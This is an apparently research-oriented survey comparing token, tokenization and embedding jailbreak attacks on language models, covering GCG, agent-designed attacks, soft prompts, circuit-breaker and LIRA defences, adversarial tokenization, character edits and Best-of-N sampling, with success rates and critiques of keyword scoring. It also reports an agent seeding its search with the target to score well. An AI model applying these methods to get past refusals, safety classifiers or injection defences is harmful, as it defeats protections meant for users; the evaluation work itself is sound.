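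Safety training may explain ARCA's low success rate on Vicuna when its tokens came after the question, but it can't explain the low rate when they came before it. In the paper's results for a version of LLaMA trained to chat without safety training, ARCA succeeded 61% of the time with its tokens after the question. With its tokens before the question, it succeeded 2% of the time, which is no higher than its rate on Vicuna from the same position.

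In the same paper, Carlini and colleagues then attacked models that accept images. They started from random noise and followed the gradient from the target text back to the pixels for at most 500 steps. They used the same collection of toxic phrases as before and succeeded every time on all four models, one of which was a second version of another.

| Model | Success rate | Mean ℓ2 distortion |
|---|---|---|
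| LLaVA | 100% | 0.86 |
| Mini GPT-4, instruction-tuned | 100% | 2.51 |
| Mini GPT-4, trained on human ratings | 100% | 2.71 |
| LLaMA Adapter | 100% | 3.91 |

The ℓ2 distortion is the Euclidean distance between the starting image and the successful one. The attack had no effective limit on distortion, so these figures show how far the optimiser happened to move before it succeeded. The paper describes LLaVA as ten times more vulnerable than the other models, but the distortion it reports for the others is only about three to four and a half times as large.

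Mini GPT-4 is the closest comparison with the text attacks because it adds an image encoder to Vicuna and leaves Vicuna's parameters unchanged. LLaVA trained Vicuna further, which could have weakened its safety training. With the same Vicuna parameters, every image attack succeeded, while the token attacks failed at least 92% of the time.

### Does the conjecture follow?

From these results, Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text optimiser may be able to get harmful output from an aligned model that reads only text. The pictures had shown that some input vectors produce harmful output, and the GPT-2 tests had shown that existing attacks miss token sequences that work.

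The picture result implies that an embedding attack with as many positions would also succeed, since the attacker could supply the encoder's vectors directly. It is not direct evidence about token attacks, because those vectors need not match any token's embedding.

The GPT-2 tests show that a failed attack is weak evidence of robustness, but they don't show that Vicuna has a weakness to find. If ARCA finds a solution in 11.1% of the cases where one exists, as it did in the tests, its 8% success rate on Vicuna would suggest that solutions exist in about 72% of cases. But ARCA also made GPT-2 produce toxic text 84% of the time when its tokens came after the question, and a detection rate of 84% would lower the estimate to about 10%. Vicuna differs from GPT-2 in both its safety training and the kind of target, so the tests don't establish which rate applies to it.

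The conjecture is a weak claim, since a single harmful answer from a better search would confirm it. Zou and colleagues confirmed it the same summer, when they published GCG and got harmful answers from Vicuna and Llama 2. The stronger claim that text gives an attacker as much control as images do needs evidence about how much token search can achieve.

### A newer test with a reachable answer

GCG requires a lot of computation, which led researchers to modify it. *Mask-GCG* (2025) lists four modifications: a small draft model that screens candidates, momentum that carries over gradient information from earlier steps, swaps at several positions at once, and Faster-GCG, which accounts for the distance between tokens. Developers usually tested each modification on their own choice of models and requests, so the reported gains are hard to compare.

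Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026), in *Claudini*, ran 33 published methods on one task with the same compute. Each attack could use 15 tokens to make the model output 10 tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. They argue that this is possible because 15 tokens have room for the 10 target tokens and an instruction to repeat them. The table gives the loss on held-out targets.

| Method | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 2 7B | Average of five models |
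|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA (2021) | 11.17 | 12.15 | 11.01 |
| ARCA (2023) | 12.26 | 9.51 | 7.11 |
| GCG (2023) | 7.62 | 4.15 | 4.43 |
| Corrected gradients, from Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) | 4.04 | 3.69 | 3.43 |
| Corrected gradients with automatically tuned settings | 2.24 | 3.16 | 2.51 |
| Method designed by an AI agent (2026) | 0.27 | 4.49 | 1.85 |

The paper defines the loss as a sum over the 10 target tokens, but its figures are about the size expected of a per-token average. A model that spread its probability evenly over Llama 2's 32,000 tokens would have a loss of 10.4 per token, or 104 in total. If the figures are averages, GBDA's final loss on Llama 2 was worse than that of an even spread, and GCG's 4.15 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1.6% per target token. In that case, GCG made the targets far more likely but would rarely have made the model produce them.

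Three of the four modifications in *Mask-GCG* modestly beat GCG's average of 4.43, with averages between 3.85 and 4.10. Faster-GCG was much worse, at about 10.8. The regularised relaxation of Jacob Chacko and colleagues, which had beaten GCG on several chat models in its developers' own tests, came second to last. Panfilov and colleagues point out that a method can do badly in this comparison and still be a good jailbreak, because they removed most of the components designed specifically to get past refusals.

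Panfilov and colleagues produced the agent-designed method by running Claude Opus 4.6 in a loop with access to the published methods and a scoring program. The model wrote a new attack program, read the score and tried again. The best design combined two methods described earlier, the dense-to-sparse optimisation of Hu and colleagues and the gradient scaling of Li, Guo and colleagues. On the Qwen model used for development, its loss was less than a tenth of the best that conventional automatic tuning achieved with 25 published methods. On Llama 2, however, plain GCG with tuned settings reached a loss of 3.05, lower than any of the agent's designs.

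Another agent, running GPT-5.5, noticed that it could start the search from a prompt that already contained the target. On Qwen 2.5 7B this gave a loss of 0.04, or a probability of about 96% per token. Panfilov and colleagues excluded the trick from their main comparison because it doesn't measure how well a method searches. But it confirms that 15-token solutions exist on this model, so nearly all of GCG's loss of 7.62 came from the search, not from a limit on what tokens can do. The GPT-2 tests had shown the same search failure in older attacks on a much smaller model.

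The trick also shows that Fort's estimate of token capacity can be much too low. At the rate he measured on a 70-million-parameter model, 15 tokens would force about two arbitrary tokens, but here they forced 10. Unlike Fort's model, Qwen 2.5 7B had learned to follow instructions such as a request to repeat something.

### What a better search buys, and what it costs

Panfilov and colleagues tried the agent-designed methods on two safety-focused models. One, GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, is an OpenAI model that judges whether a message breaks a safety policy. The attack adds 30 tokens to a harmful request to make the model label it safe. On 40 requests the agent had not seen, the best published method succeeded 47.5% of the time, and the best methods from two independent agent runs succeeded 75% and 80%.

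Meta-SecAlign is a chat model trained to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model should treat only as data. The attack had to make the model output one harmless word instead of following the user. On the 70-billion-parameter version, the best tuned published method succeeded 82% of the time and agent-designed methods 100%. On the 8-billion-parameter version, the best agent-designed method succeeded 92% of the time. The agents had developed these methods on random targets and unrelated models, without using Meta-SecAlign. However, forcing one word is much easier than getting a useful answer to a harmful request.

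Researchers now often fix the compute for such comparisons in FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations. Panfilov and colleagues use the estimate that one pass through a model takes about 2N operations per token, where N is the number of parameters. For a 12-billion-parameter model and about 50 tokens of text, the 257,000 passes of a GCG run take roughly 3 × 10¹⁷ operations. The team allowed each attack that many operations on the safeguard model, a third as many on the random targets, and 10¹⁸ on the larger Meta-SecAlign.

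Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) report in *TROPT* that one GCG run against Gemma 3 12B took about 149 minutes on a single GPU with a widely used program, and about 60 minutes with their own faster version. They also compared 14 token attacks at 3 × 10¹⁷ operations on four newer models, using 15 harmful requests with three random starts each. PAL, a variant of GCG that mainly changes how the search samples its candidates, had the best average rank, about 3 out of 14, against 4.5 for GCG. PAL's lead is only just significant, since a difference of less than 1.48 could be chance.

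The comparison also included RAL, a version of PAL that replaces the gradient with random numbers. RAL is close to a search with a randomly drawn shortlist, which would be the clean test of what the gradient contributes. It ranked about fifth, statistically tied with GCG. PAL beat RAL by about two ranks, so the gradient probably helped, but RAL also tested only a quarter as many candidates per step, which could explain some of the difference.

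A lower loss usually meant a more successful jailbreak, with a correlation of 0.90 between the rankings of the 14 attacks by loss and by jailbreak success. But the search was not the only limit on success. In a separate experiment on Gemma 3 12B, Ben-Tov and Sharif optimised each suffix on one request and tested it on 100 others. Replacing the stock opening phrase with an answer written by a jailbroken copy of the model raised the median success score by more than half. A human-written jailbreak template brought every suffix above 60%, and Ben-Tov and Sharif attribute most of that success to the template itself.

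Researchers are still changing how the search divides its compute. *Breadth Beats Depth* (September 2026) notes that GCG-style attacks test many suffixes at each step but continue from only a few, and proposes spreading the compute over more of them.

### The remaining gap

A token attack's success rate limits how much better an embedding attack could do, because no attack can succeed more than 100% of the time. If the token attack succeeds on 97% of requests, an embedding attack can exceed that rate by at most 3 percentage points.

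*SoK* (short for systematisation of knowledge; Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) ran 13 text attacks on 10 models. The one closest to a token attack, LLM-Adaptive, combines a human-written template with a search over suffix tokens. *SoK* calls it gradient-based, but *Claudini* and *TROPT* class it as a random search without gradients. It succeeded on 91% to 97% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The gap in success rates can therefore be as small as 3 to 9 points on models with ordinary safety training and no further defence. Part of LLM-Adaptive's success comes from the template, so this is better evidence about text attacks in general than about token search.

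On four other models, including o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the same attack succeeded at most 5% of the time. These results are hard to interpret because the search needs the probability of the answer's first token, which companies may not reveal for models they host. Other text attacks did much better on some of these models. One, which uses a language model to rewrite and disguise the request, succeeded 68.5% of the time on o1-mini and 79.5% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The newest of the 10 models date from 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems.

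The difference in compute has shrunk much less than the difference in success. LLM-Adaptive took 668 seconds and about 444,000 tokens per request on Llama 3 8B, while GCG takes about an hour on a slightly larger model. Beyer and colleagues needed about 5 seconds for an embedding attack. The hardware and models differ, but text attacks that rely on a token search still appear to be at least 100 times slower.

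On defended models, how large the gap can be depends on the defence. The 100% success rate on the larger Meta-SecAlign leaves no gap, and the results on the smaller version and on the safeguard model leave at most 8 and 20 points. Xu and colleagues found that circuit breakers, a defence that trains a model to disrupt its own harmful outputs, cut LLM-Adaptive's success by about 90% on both models they tested, leaving a success rate of roughly 10%. The gap on those models could be anywhere from zero to 90 points, because none of the 13 attacks in their benchmark was an embedding attack.

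## Embedding attacks and token attacks run on the same models

Measuring the gap directly requires running both kinds of attack on the same model, with the same requests and the same judge. In the few studies that have done this, the embedding attack's success rate ranged from slightly below the token attack's to more than 60 percentage points above it, depending on which embedding attack was used and what counted as a success.

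### Added vectors and GCG's published rates

In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn and colleagues ran the embedding attack themselves and quoted the token-attack rates from Zou and colleagues. They used AdvBench, Zou and colleagues' set of 520 harmful requests, and added 1, 5 or 20 free vectors after each unchanged request. At every step, they moved each entry of each vector by the same fixed amount in whichever direction lowered the target loss. This method, signed gradient descent, was the most stable of the five they tried. The individual attack optimises new vectors for each request, and the universal attack looks for one set that works on many requests.

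The table gives success rates for the individual version with 1, 5 and 20 vectors.

| Model | At the first compliant opening | At any check during the run | GCG, as quoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 53.8% / 58.8% / 68.5% | 89.4% / 96.7% / 100% | 56.0% |
| Vicuna | 93.7% / 93.3% / 93.3% | 99.4% / 98.8% / 97.9% | 99.0% |
| Mistral | 93.1% / 97.7% / 98.1% | 100% / 100% / 99.4% | – |
| Llama Guard | 94.6% / 96.0% / 95.8% | 100% / 100% / 100% | – |

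Schwinn and colleagues summarise these results as 100% on every model except Vicuna, but their figures support this only at each model's best setting. Two of the four models are also odd targets. Llama Guard is a classifier that checks messages for harmful content, and the Mistral version is the base model, which was never trained to be a chat assistant.

The rates in the third column are higher partly because each request had more chances to succeed. Schwinn and colleagues ran the attack for 200 steps, generated an answer after every tenth, and counted a success if any of these answers passed. If each answer independently had a one in five chance of passing, 20 answers would include at least one success for almost 99% of requests. Answers from a single run are not independent, but on Llama 2 with one added vector, the rate still rose from 54% at the first compliant opening to 89% over the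 whole run.

Counting every chance is reasonable for a worst-case test, since someone with the weights can try as often as they like. However, the GCG rates should be compared with the first-opening results, as Schwinn and colleagues do in their discussion. In that comparison, 20 vectors beat GCG by 12.5 points on Llama 2, while one vector did about 2 points worse. On Vicuna, the embedding attack was 5 to 6 points behind GCG. Vectors can do anything that tokens can do at the same positions, so a deficit must come from where the search stopped or how the answers were scored.

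Schwinn and colleagues scored answers by keywords, an early method that also passes harmless or meaningless text. On Vicuna, answers to more than 93% of requests passed the keyword test, but their toxicity did not differ significantly from that of the unattacked model's answers (p = 0.73). The toxicity classifier misses subtle harm, so this is weak evidence that the answers were harmless, but it shows that the keyword rate alone is not enough to judge whether an attack succeeded.

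Keyword checks can also count successes as failures. The universal attack on Mistral succeeded on 97.7% of requests whether it used 1, 5 or 20 vectors. Schwinn and colleagues list 12 requests on which most attacks failed. These are 2.3% of the 520 requests, equal to the whole shortfall, and 11 of them contain the word "illegal". According to Li, Fung and colleagues, the usual keyword list can treat "illegal" as a sign of refusal, so an answer that complied and repeated the request would have counted as a failure. Mistral probably didn't resist these requests.

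### Speed, and a comparison with fine-tuning

The individual attack took 9 iterations on average to reach a compliant opening, which Schwinn and colleagues describe as four orders of magnitude faster than comparable token attacks. This holds if every candidate that GCG tests counts as an iteration, since 257,000 passes divided by 9 is about 29,000. A standard GCG run has 500 optimisation steps, so the ratio is only about 56 if each step counts as an iteration.

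Neither ratio compares the attacks at equal budgets. The 9 iterations are the average needed to reach the first opening, whereas the 257,000 passes are the total for a complete run. GCG can also test many candidates in parallel, so its disadvantage in time is smaller than in passes. The ratios also don't show how much a larger budget would raise the token attack's success rate.

Schwinn and colleagues also compared their attack with fine-tuning, a common way to remove safety training from an open model. They fine-tuned Llama 2 for 50 steps on 100 conversations with low harmlessness scores, saving memory by updating only a small set of added parameters. The fine-tuned model complied with 88.8% of 390 AdvBench requests. A universal embedding attack optimised on the other 130 requests matched this rate after 30 iterations and reached 93.6% after 90, using a quarter of the memory.

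The final difference is about 19 requests out of 390, and the set-up favoured the vectors. They were optimised on the same collection that the test requests came from, towards the kind of openings that the keyword test counts as successes, while the fine-tuning data came from elsewhere. Schwinn and colleagues also don't say what longer fine-tuning would have achieved. Even so, the attack had a practical advantage because it needed only an opening for each request, not examples of harmful answers.

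A single vector of 4,096 numbers, optimised on the 130 training requests, was enough to stop most of Llama 2's refusals. At the last iteration, it succeeded on 89.7% of the 390 unseen requests, while 20 vectors succeeded on only 66.9%. Schwinn and colleagues found that attacks from earlier iterations generally did better than those from the last one, which suggests that the optimiser was overfitting to the training requests.

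The rates on unseen requests may overstate what the vectors did. The appendix describes generating 100 tokens after the request, the vectors and the target. Read literally, this means the software supplied the compliant opening and the model only had to continue it, and models tend to continue once they have begun to comply.

### Four attacks with the same judges

In 2026, Li, Fung and colleagues ran their own embedding attack, which adjusts the prompt's vectors in place, and compared it with the added vectors from *Soft Prompt Threats* and two token attacks, GCG and BEAST. They used the 520 AdvBench requests and 320 from HarmBench, another standard collection. They counted an answer as harmful only if both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 rated it harmful. The two judges agreed on 88% of answers overall.

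Each cell gives the success rate on AdvBench and then on HarmBench.

| Model | Vectors adjusted in place | Vectors added | GCG | BEAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 79% / 50% | 46% / 33% | 29% / 22% | 25% / 44% |
| Llama 2 7B | 72% / 46% | 49% / 39% | 38% / 26% | 6% / 8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 73% / 38% | 18% / 24% | 8% / 7% | 5% / 13% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 76% / 50% | 18% / 17% | 23% / 19% | 15% / 17% |

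The choice of embedding attack matters at least as much as the choice between an embedding attack and a token attack. Vectors adjusted in place beat GCG by 34 to 64 points on AdvBench. Added vectors beat it by only 10 to 17 points on three of the models, across both collections, and did slightly worse than GCG on Llama 3.2. On Llama 2, added vectors beat GCG by 12 points on AdvBench, close to the 12.5 points from the 2024 first-opening figures.

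The success rates also depend heavily on the scoring method. GCG succeeded on 55% of the AdvBench requests to Llama 2 when scored by keywords, almost the same as the 56% Zou and colleagues had reported, but on only 38% when scored by the judges. The success rate of added vectors on Llama 3.2 fell from 83% when scored by keywords to 18% when scored by the judges. Many of those vectors produced an answer that didn't refuse but also wasn't harmful.

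Li, Fung and colleagues pooled the errors over all eight combinations of model and request set. The keyword test passed answers that both judges considered safe in 33% of cases for added vectors, 32% for GCG and 19% for the in-place attack. It rejected answers that both judges considered harmful in 15%, 8% and 22% of cases respectively. The answers it wrongly passed included a compliant-sounding list of baking ingredients, one syllable repeated for 256 tokens, and a refusal written in Chinese. On balance, the keyword test inflated the success rate by about 24 points for GCG and about 18 for added vectors, but slightly lowered it for the in-place attack.

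The in-place attack had advantages besides being continuous. It could change every vector in the formatted prompt, including the markers around the request, which a person typing into a chat window can't change. It also had up to four passes at each request, while the other attacks had one. If an answer contained a refusal phrase, the next pass restarted with a longer target.

After its first pass, the in-place attack succeeded on 48% of AdvBench requests to Vicuna, 22% to Llama 2 and 62% to Llama 3.2, judged by keywords. By the same measure, added vectors succeeded on 70%, 41% and 83% in their single pass. Three more passes raised the in-place rates by 23 to 38 points. Li, Fung and colleagues don't give judge ratings after the first pass, so we can't tell how much of the in-place attack's lead comes from the way it changes the prompt and how much from the repeated attempts.

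### Limiting how much of each vector the attacker controls

Unlike added vectors, the strongest embedding attacks leave no room for improvement on many models. Easley and Farquhar's unrestricted attack almost always succeeded, so they varied the share of each vector's entries that the attacker could change, from 1 in 32 to all of them. The changeable entries were the same at every position.

When the attack could change only 112 entries in Gemma 2 9B, the smallest share, it succeeded more than 49% of the time against ordinary safety training and two comparison defences. When it could change every entry, 32 times as many, the rates were 94% to 95%, an increase of less than 47 points. Even the weakest attacker was strong, because 112 entries carry 1,792 bits at 16 bits each, while a token from Gemma's vocabulary of about 256,000 carries about 18 bits.

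Easley and Farquhar also attacked the same versions of Gemma 2 9B with PEZ, the token attack that rounds to real tokens during the search. Their defence, LIRA, trains the model to represent a harmful request internally as if it were one it would refuse. An adversarial version also trains the early layers to find ways around the defence, then repairs them.

| Version of Gemma 2 9B | Embedding attack, all entries free | PEZ, 60 tokens and 10 tries |
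|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 95.3% | 57.1% |
| Gradient difference | 93.9% | 44.5% |
| Circuit breakers | 93.7% | 22.2% |
| LIRA | 75.0% | 19.0% |
| Adversarial LIRA | 49.2% | 1.5% |

Gradient difference trains the model to make unwanted answers less likely while keeping the wanted ones likely. The embedding attack was 38 to 72 points ahead of PEZ on all five versions. This gap is only approximate because people rated the PEZ answers, without knowing which method had produced them, while Gemini 2.0 Flash rated the others. PEZ also had ten tries per request, which narrows the gap.

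Token attacks can look much weaker than this when nobody adapts them to the model. On the smaller Gemma 2 2B with ordinary safety training, the versions of GCG and PEZ from a standard test suite each succeeded on about 2% of requests, while Easley and Farquhar's embedding attack succeeded on 87%. Easley and Farquhar raised the success rate of PEZ substantially by tuning it and giving it more tokens and more tries, but they had much less success with GCG.

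The embedding figures still depend on Easley and Farquhar's other restriction, which sets very small gradients to zero. This limits the optimiser without directly limiting which vectors it may reach. An attacker could easily get around it by multiplying the loss by ten, which would lift more gradients above the threshold without changing which vectors work. A defence that only shrank the gradients would also look stronger in this test. The 49% for adversarial LIRA is therefore not an upper bound on what an embedding attack can do to that model, although Easley and Farquhar present the attack as a way to bound attackers' capabilities. Under the same rules, though, the attack was harder against adversarial LIRA than against the other versions.

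### Circuit breakers

The circuit-breaker defence was one of the first claimed to be robust against embedding attacks. Its training pushes the model's internal vectors for harmful content away from their original directions while keeping the vectors for ordinary content unchanged. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) tested circuit-breaker versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B with an attack that optimised the input embeddings to make the model start its reply by complying. The attack succeeded on 15.7% of requests to the Mistral model and 9.6% of requests to the Llama model.

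In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Schwinn and Geisler showed that the original test had used a weak attack. They raised both attack success rates to 100% with three simple changes. The original attack was very sensitive to its step size, so a poor setting could make the model look robust. They also generated several answers for each attack and counted the attack as successful if any of them was harmful.

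The 100% is also a rate over several generations, so it doesn't tell us how often a single answer was harmful. Easley and Farquhar's results give some idea of the single-answer rate, although they trained their own versions of the defence and restricted the attacker. Compared with ordinary safety training, circuit breakers reduced the share of requests on which their attack succeeded from 94% to 66% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 87% to 52% for Gemma 2 2B, but had no measurable effect for Gemma 2 9B, where the rates were 95% and 94%.

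The models look more robust against text attacks, both in the PEZ results above and in the earlier tests by Xu and colleagues. A developer who hosts a model and accepts only text could reasonably value that protection, but one who publishes the weights gets much less from it.

### Telling models apart when every model fails

Schwinn and Geisler also ran their improved attack on Llama 2, Vicuna and Mistral 7B, and it succeeded on 100% of requests to each, so success rate can't rank these models. This matters because, by Xu and colleagues' count, 20 of 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys measure attacks by success rate alone.

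Making success harder can recover a ranking of the models. In the 2024 experiments, attacks succeeded close to 100% of the time on every model when any of the 20 checks counted. When only the first compliant opening counted, the success rate was 54% to 69% on Llama 2 and above 93% on the other models. Limiting the attacker's entries or gradients has a similar effect. But the order may depend on the limit, and there is no obvious value to choose because no real attacker faces these limits.

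Success rates below 100% aren't always enough to rank models either. The in-place attack of Li, Fung and colleagues did about equally well on AdvBench against all four models. The 95% confidence intervals for its highest and lowest rates, 75% to 82% on Vicuna and 68% to 76% on Llama 2, overlap. On HarmBench, most of the variation was between requests, and 36% of requests failed on all four models, compared with the 9% expected if failures were independent. Models of this size may be unable to answer some of these requests in a way that both judges would call harmful, even without safety training.

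Embedding attacks can help check an evaluation even though every ordinary model fails against them. Schwinn and Geisler consider them unrealistically strong for models that companies host themselves, but recommend them as a sanity check. If an attack succeeds 100% of the time on several undefended models and 10% of the time on a defended one, the evaluator should change the optimiser, the starting point and the number of generations before trusting the 10% figure.

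The results are harder to interpret when the two kinds of attack lead to different conclusions about which model is weaker. GCG succeeded on 38% of AdvBench requests to Llama 2 and 8% to Qwen3, while the in-place embedding attack succeeded on 72% and 73%. The models may have similar weaknesses that are harder for the token search to find in Qwen3, in which case a better search would narrow the difference. Or fewer texts may get past Qwen3's refusals, in which case the embedding attack doesn't measure a difference that matters to anyone who deploys the model behind a text interface. BEAST's results don't settle which explanation is right, since its success rates were 6% on Llama 2 and 5% on Qwen3.

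## Unusual tokenizations and character edits

A token attack counts as a text attack only if typing some text would produce its tokens, and many token sequences can't be produced that way. A tokenizer turns each string into one particular sequence, while many other sequences spell the same string. An attacker who can send token IDs directly to the model can use any of these sequences, which gives them more freedom than an attacker who types text, but much less than one who supplies embedding vectors.

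### One string, many splits

Most current language models use byte-pair encoding (BPE). To build the vocabulary, software starts with single characters, finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a large collection of text, and adds the merged pair as a new token. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. The tokenizer then splits a new string into characters and applies the same merges in the same order.

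A toy tokenizer might have only three merges, applied in the order a + n, an + a, b + an. It starts with the six letters of "banana". The first merge gives [b, an, an, a], the second gives [b, an, ana], and the third gives [ban, ana], which is the word's canonical tokenization. The vocabulary holds six tokens (a, b, n, an, ana and ban), which can spell "banana" in ten ways. The other nine, such as [b, an, ana] or the six single letters, are non-canonical. They decode to the same text, but the tokenizer never outputs them.

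The canonical split may look unnatural. Llama 3's tokenizer splits "penguin" into [p, enguin], although [peng, uin] spells the same word (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025, *Adversarial Tokenization*). The number of possible splits grows exponentially with the length of the string, up to 2ᵐ⁻¹ for m characters, because each of the m − 1 gaps between characters either separates two tokens or doesn't.

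### Strings, token numbers and vectors

An attacker who types text can reach only canonical token sequences. An attacker who submits token IDs can reach any sequence, including [b, an, ana], which the tokenizer never produces from a string. An attacker who submits vectors can reach all of these, as well as vectors that lie between token embeddings. Each attacker can reach everything the previous one can, so at the same positions the lowest possible loss either falls or stays the same at each step.

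Most hosted services accept only strings, and Geh and colleagues acknowledge that this blocks attacks based on non-canonical tokenizations. But anyone who runs a model with published weights can supply token IDs as easily as embedding vectors. Hosted systems that accept vectors are a separate case.

### Checking that an attack survives as text

Gradient-guided searches choose among token numbers, so the result may not be canonical. Suppose that a search with the banana vocabulary ends with [ban, a]. When the attacker pastes the text "bana" into a chat window, the tokenizer merges b, a, n, a into b, an, a and then into b, ana. The model receives [b, ana], which shares no token with the sequence that the attacker optimised, so the loss measured in the search is for a different input.

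Decoding and re-encoding changes 5 of the 36 possible two-token sequences in this vocabulary. The risk grows with length. If each of the 19 internal boundaries in a 20-token suffix survived 95% of the time (a made-up figure), only about 38% of suffixes would re-encode to the same tokens. The ends of the suffix can also merge with the surrounding text.

The remedy is to decode each candidate to text, tokenize the text again and discard the candidate if the tokens have changed. This re-tokenization check doesn't require running the model. Checking at every step keeps the search among sequences that a person could type, whereas checking only at the end may throw away the whole result. Without the check, a reported success rate applies to attackers who can send token IDs directly. It may overstate the success rate of attackers who can only type text, by an amount that depends on how many sequences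 change when re-tokenized and how many of those still work.

### How much meaning survives

A non-canonical split would be a poor attack if the model could no longer follow the request. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this with three chat models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, without extra training, on 20 benchmarks of ordinary questions. They gave each model the questions in the canonical split, in a random finer split and as single characters.

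| Model | Performance kept, random split | Performance kept, single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The models that scored highest on the canonical text also kept the most of their performance. Finer splits generally reduced performance more, though they helped in a few tasks. Splitting long numbers into groups of three from the right instead of the left raised Llama's arithmetic accuracy from 36.5% to 70.2%.

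Zheng and colleagues also looked at when in training this robustness appears. Base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, produced near-gibberish when the prompt was split into single characters. Yet the base version of Llama 3.1 repeated an oddly split word correctly 91% of the time, about as often as the chat version. Both versions did little better than chance at telling an odd split from a real misspelling. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a base model treats the text as full of typing errors and continues in the same style, whereas a chat model has learned to answer fluently however the question looks.

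They did not test refusals, but Geh and colleagues tested both refusals and how well models recover the meaning. On 15 multiple-choice questions, the accuracy of Llama 3 (1 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (2 billion) and OLMo 2 (7 billion) fell gradually as the split moved further from the canonical one. OLMo 2 lost the least accuracy of the three, probably because the other two models were much smaller, but it lost the most in the comparison by Zheng and colleagues. For one harmful request, the canonical split tended to get the least useful answers. Compliance rose with distance from the canonical split on OLMo 2. On Llama 3 it rose and then fell, perhaps because the model was losing the meaning of the request.

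### How far refusals weaken

Geh and colleagues then kept the text of each request unchanged and searched for the tokenization that made a compliant opening most likely. The table shows the share of answers that a judge model gave the highest harmfulness score, across 32 answers to each of the 520 AdvBench requests.

| Model | Canonical split | GCG suffix | Searched split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 1.1% | 7.2% | 23.7% |
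| Gemma 2 | 0.6% | 20.1% | 6.1% |
| OLMo 2 | 0.3% | 1.3% | 10.8% |

These rates look low beside earlier ones because they count every answer, while other studies often count a request as broken if any answer is harmful. GCG also ran for 100 steps here instead of the usual 500, so the comparison probably understates how well it works. The search for splits was also limited, testing only 128 random neighbours of the current split at each step.

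The effect varies a lot by model. On a second set of 100 requests, the searched split raised the success rate on Llama 3 from 5% to 39%, but on Gemma 2 only from 0.1% to 1.4%. Unusual splits can also strengthen AutoDAN, an attack that evolves a prompt around the request. On OLMo 2, AutoDAN alone succeeded in 18% of answers, compared with 55% when the request inside its prompt was split unusually. On Llama 3, the combination did worse than the split alone.

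Llama Guard, a separate safety classifier, labelled 3% of the AdvBench requests as safe in the canonical split and 16% in the splits that Geh and colleagues had found for the chat models. They had not optimised these splits to get past Llama Guard.

Geh and colleagues use the scale of training to explain why a model can understand a request in an unusual split but not refuse it. Pre-training covers an enormous amount of text, including misspellings and odd fragments, so the model learns what a word means in many splits. Safety training uses far less data, all of it in the canonical split, so refusal may not carry over to other splits.

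### Changing the characters

A user who enters text can't directly choose how the tokenizer splits it, but can edit the text to change the split. One wrong letter may break a familiar word into several unfamiliar tokens, though a person can still read the word easily.

Edit distance measures such changes by counting the single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one string into another, so "Hello" and "Helo" are one edit apart. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a gradient-free attack that repeatedly makes the edit that raises the loss most. Against BERT, a small language model, classifying news articles, it succeeded 98.5% of the time with an average of 3.7 edits. A gradient-based attack that replaces tokens succeeded 85.9% of the time and changed about 55 characters on average.

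The attack also succeeded more than 95% of the time against Llama 2 and Vicuna, but these models were again used as classifiers, and fooling a classifier is easier than getting past a model's refusals.

*Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2026) measured how much higher five open models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, scored the most likely refusing first word than the most likely complying one. Adding spaces inside words, chosen to shrink this difference, made the complying word score higher on 80% to 100% of the requests that the models had initially been inclined to refuse. Only 48% of the resulting answers were harmful, because a model that starts to comply may still go on to refuse or give a useless answer.

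Several control experiments support the explanation that breaking up words weakens the refusal. Random edits to words that signal danger succeeded 1.2 to 1.9 times as often as edits to neutral words, although a stricter judge confirmed this on only four of six models. Unusual Unicode characters that changed the tokens without splitting the dangerous words had less than half the effect of spaces. Li, Wu and Liu also searched 30,000 examples from three public safety datasets and found no deliberately broken-up requests. They couldn't inspect the private data behind the models they tested, so the search is only indirect evidence about how those models were trained.

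### Success as the number of tries grows

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) scramble, capitalise and alter a request's characters at random, without optimising the edits. They send a new version each time until an answer is harmful or they have made N tries. With up to 10,000 tries on each of 159 requests, they succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-4o, 78% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% to Gemini 1.5 Pro. People checked every answer that the judge model had flagged, but answers that gave only partial information still counted as successes.

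The attack needs only a text interface. With 100 tries per request, it succeeded on 41% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With 500 tries, it succeeded on 24% to 68% of requests across the three models. These rates were 3.5 to 22 times those from sending the requests unchanged the same number of times, so the edits matter as well as the repetition.

Hughes and colleagues fitted the success rate (ASR) with a power law:

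−log(ASR) = a N⁻ᵇ

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rates of 41% at 100 tries and 78% at 10,000 imply b ≈ 0.28. Each tenfold increase in tries then multiplies −log(ASR) by about 0.53, which gives 62% at 1,000 tries and 88% at 100,000. The curve flattens but keeps rising toward 100%. Fits to the first 1,000 tries predicted the text results at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points, and usually underestimated the final rate when it was high.

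Slow growth of this kind doesn't require anything unusual in the model. If each try at a request succeeds with probability p, the chance that all N tries fail is (1 − p)ᴺ, which shrinks exponentially. But p differs between requests. If one request has p = 10% and another has p = 0.1%, their average success rate is about 55% after 100 tries, 82% after 1,000 and nearly 100% after 10,000, because the easy request almost always succeeds within 100 tries and the hard one usually takes far longer. In a larger collection with a wide spread of difficulty, the average rises over many more tries.

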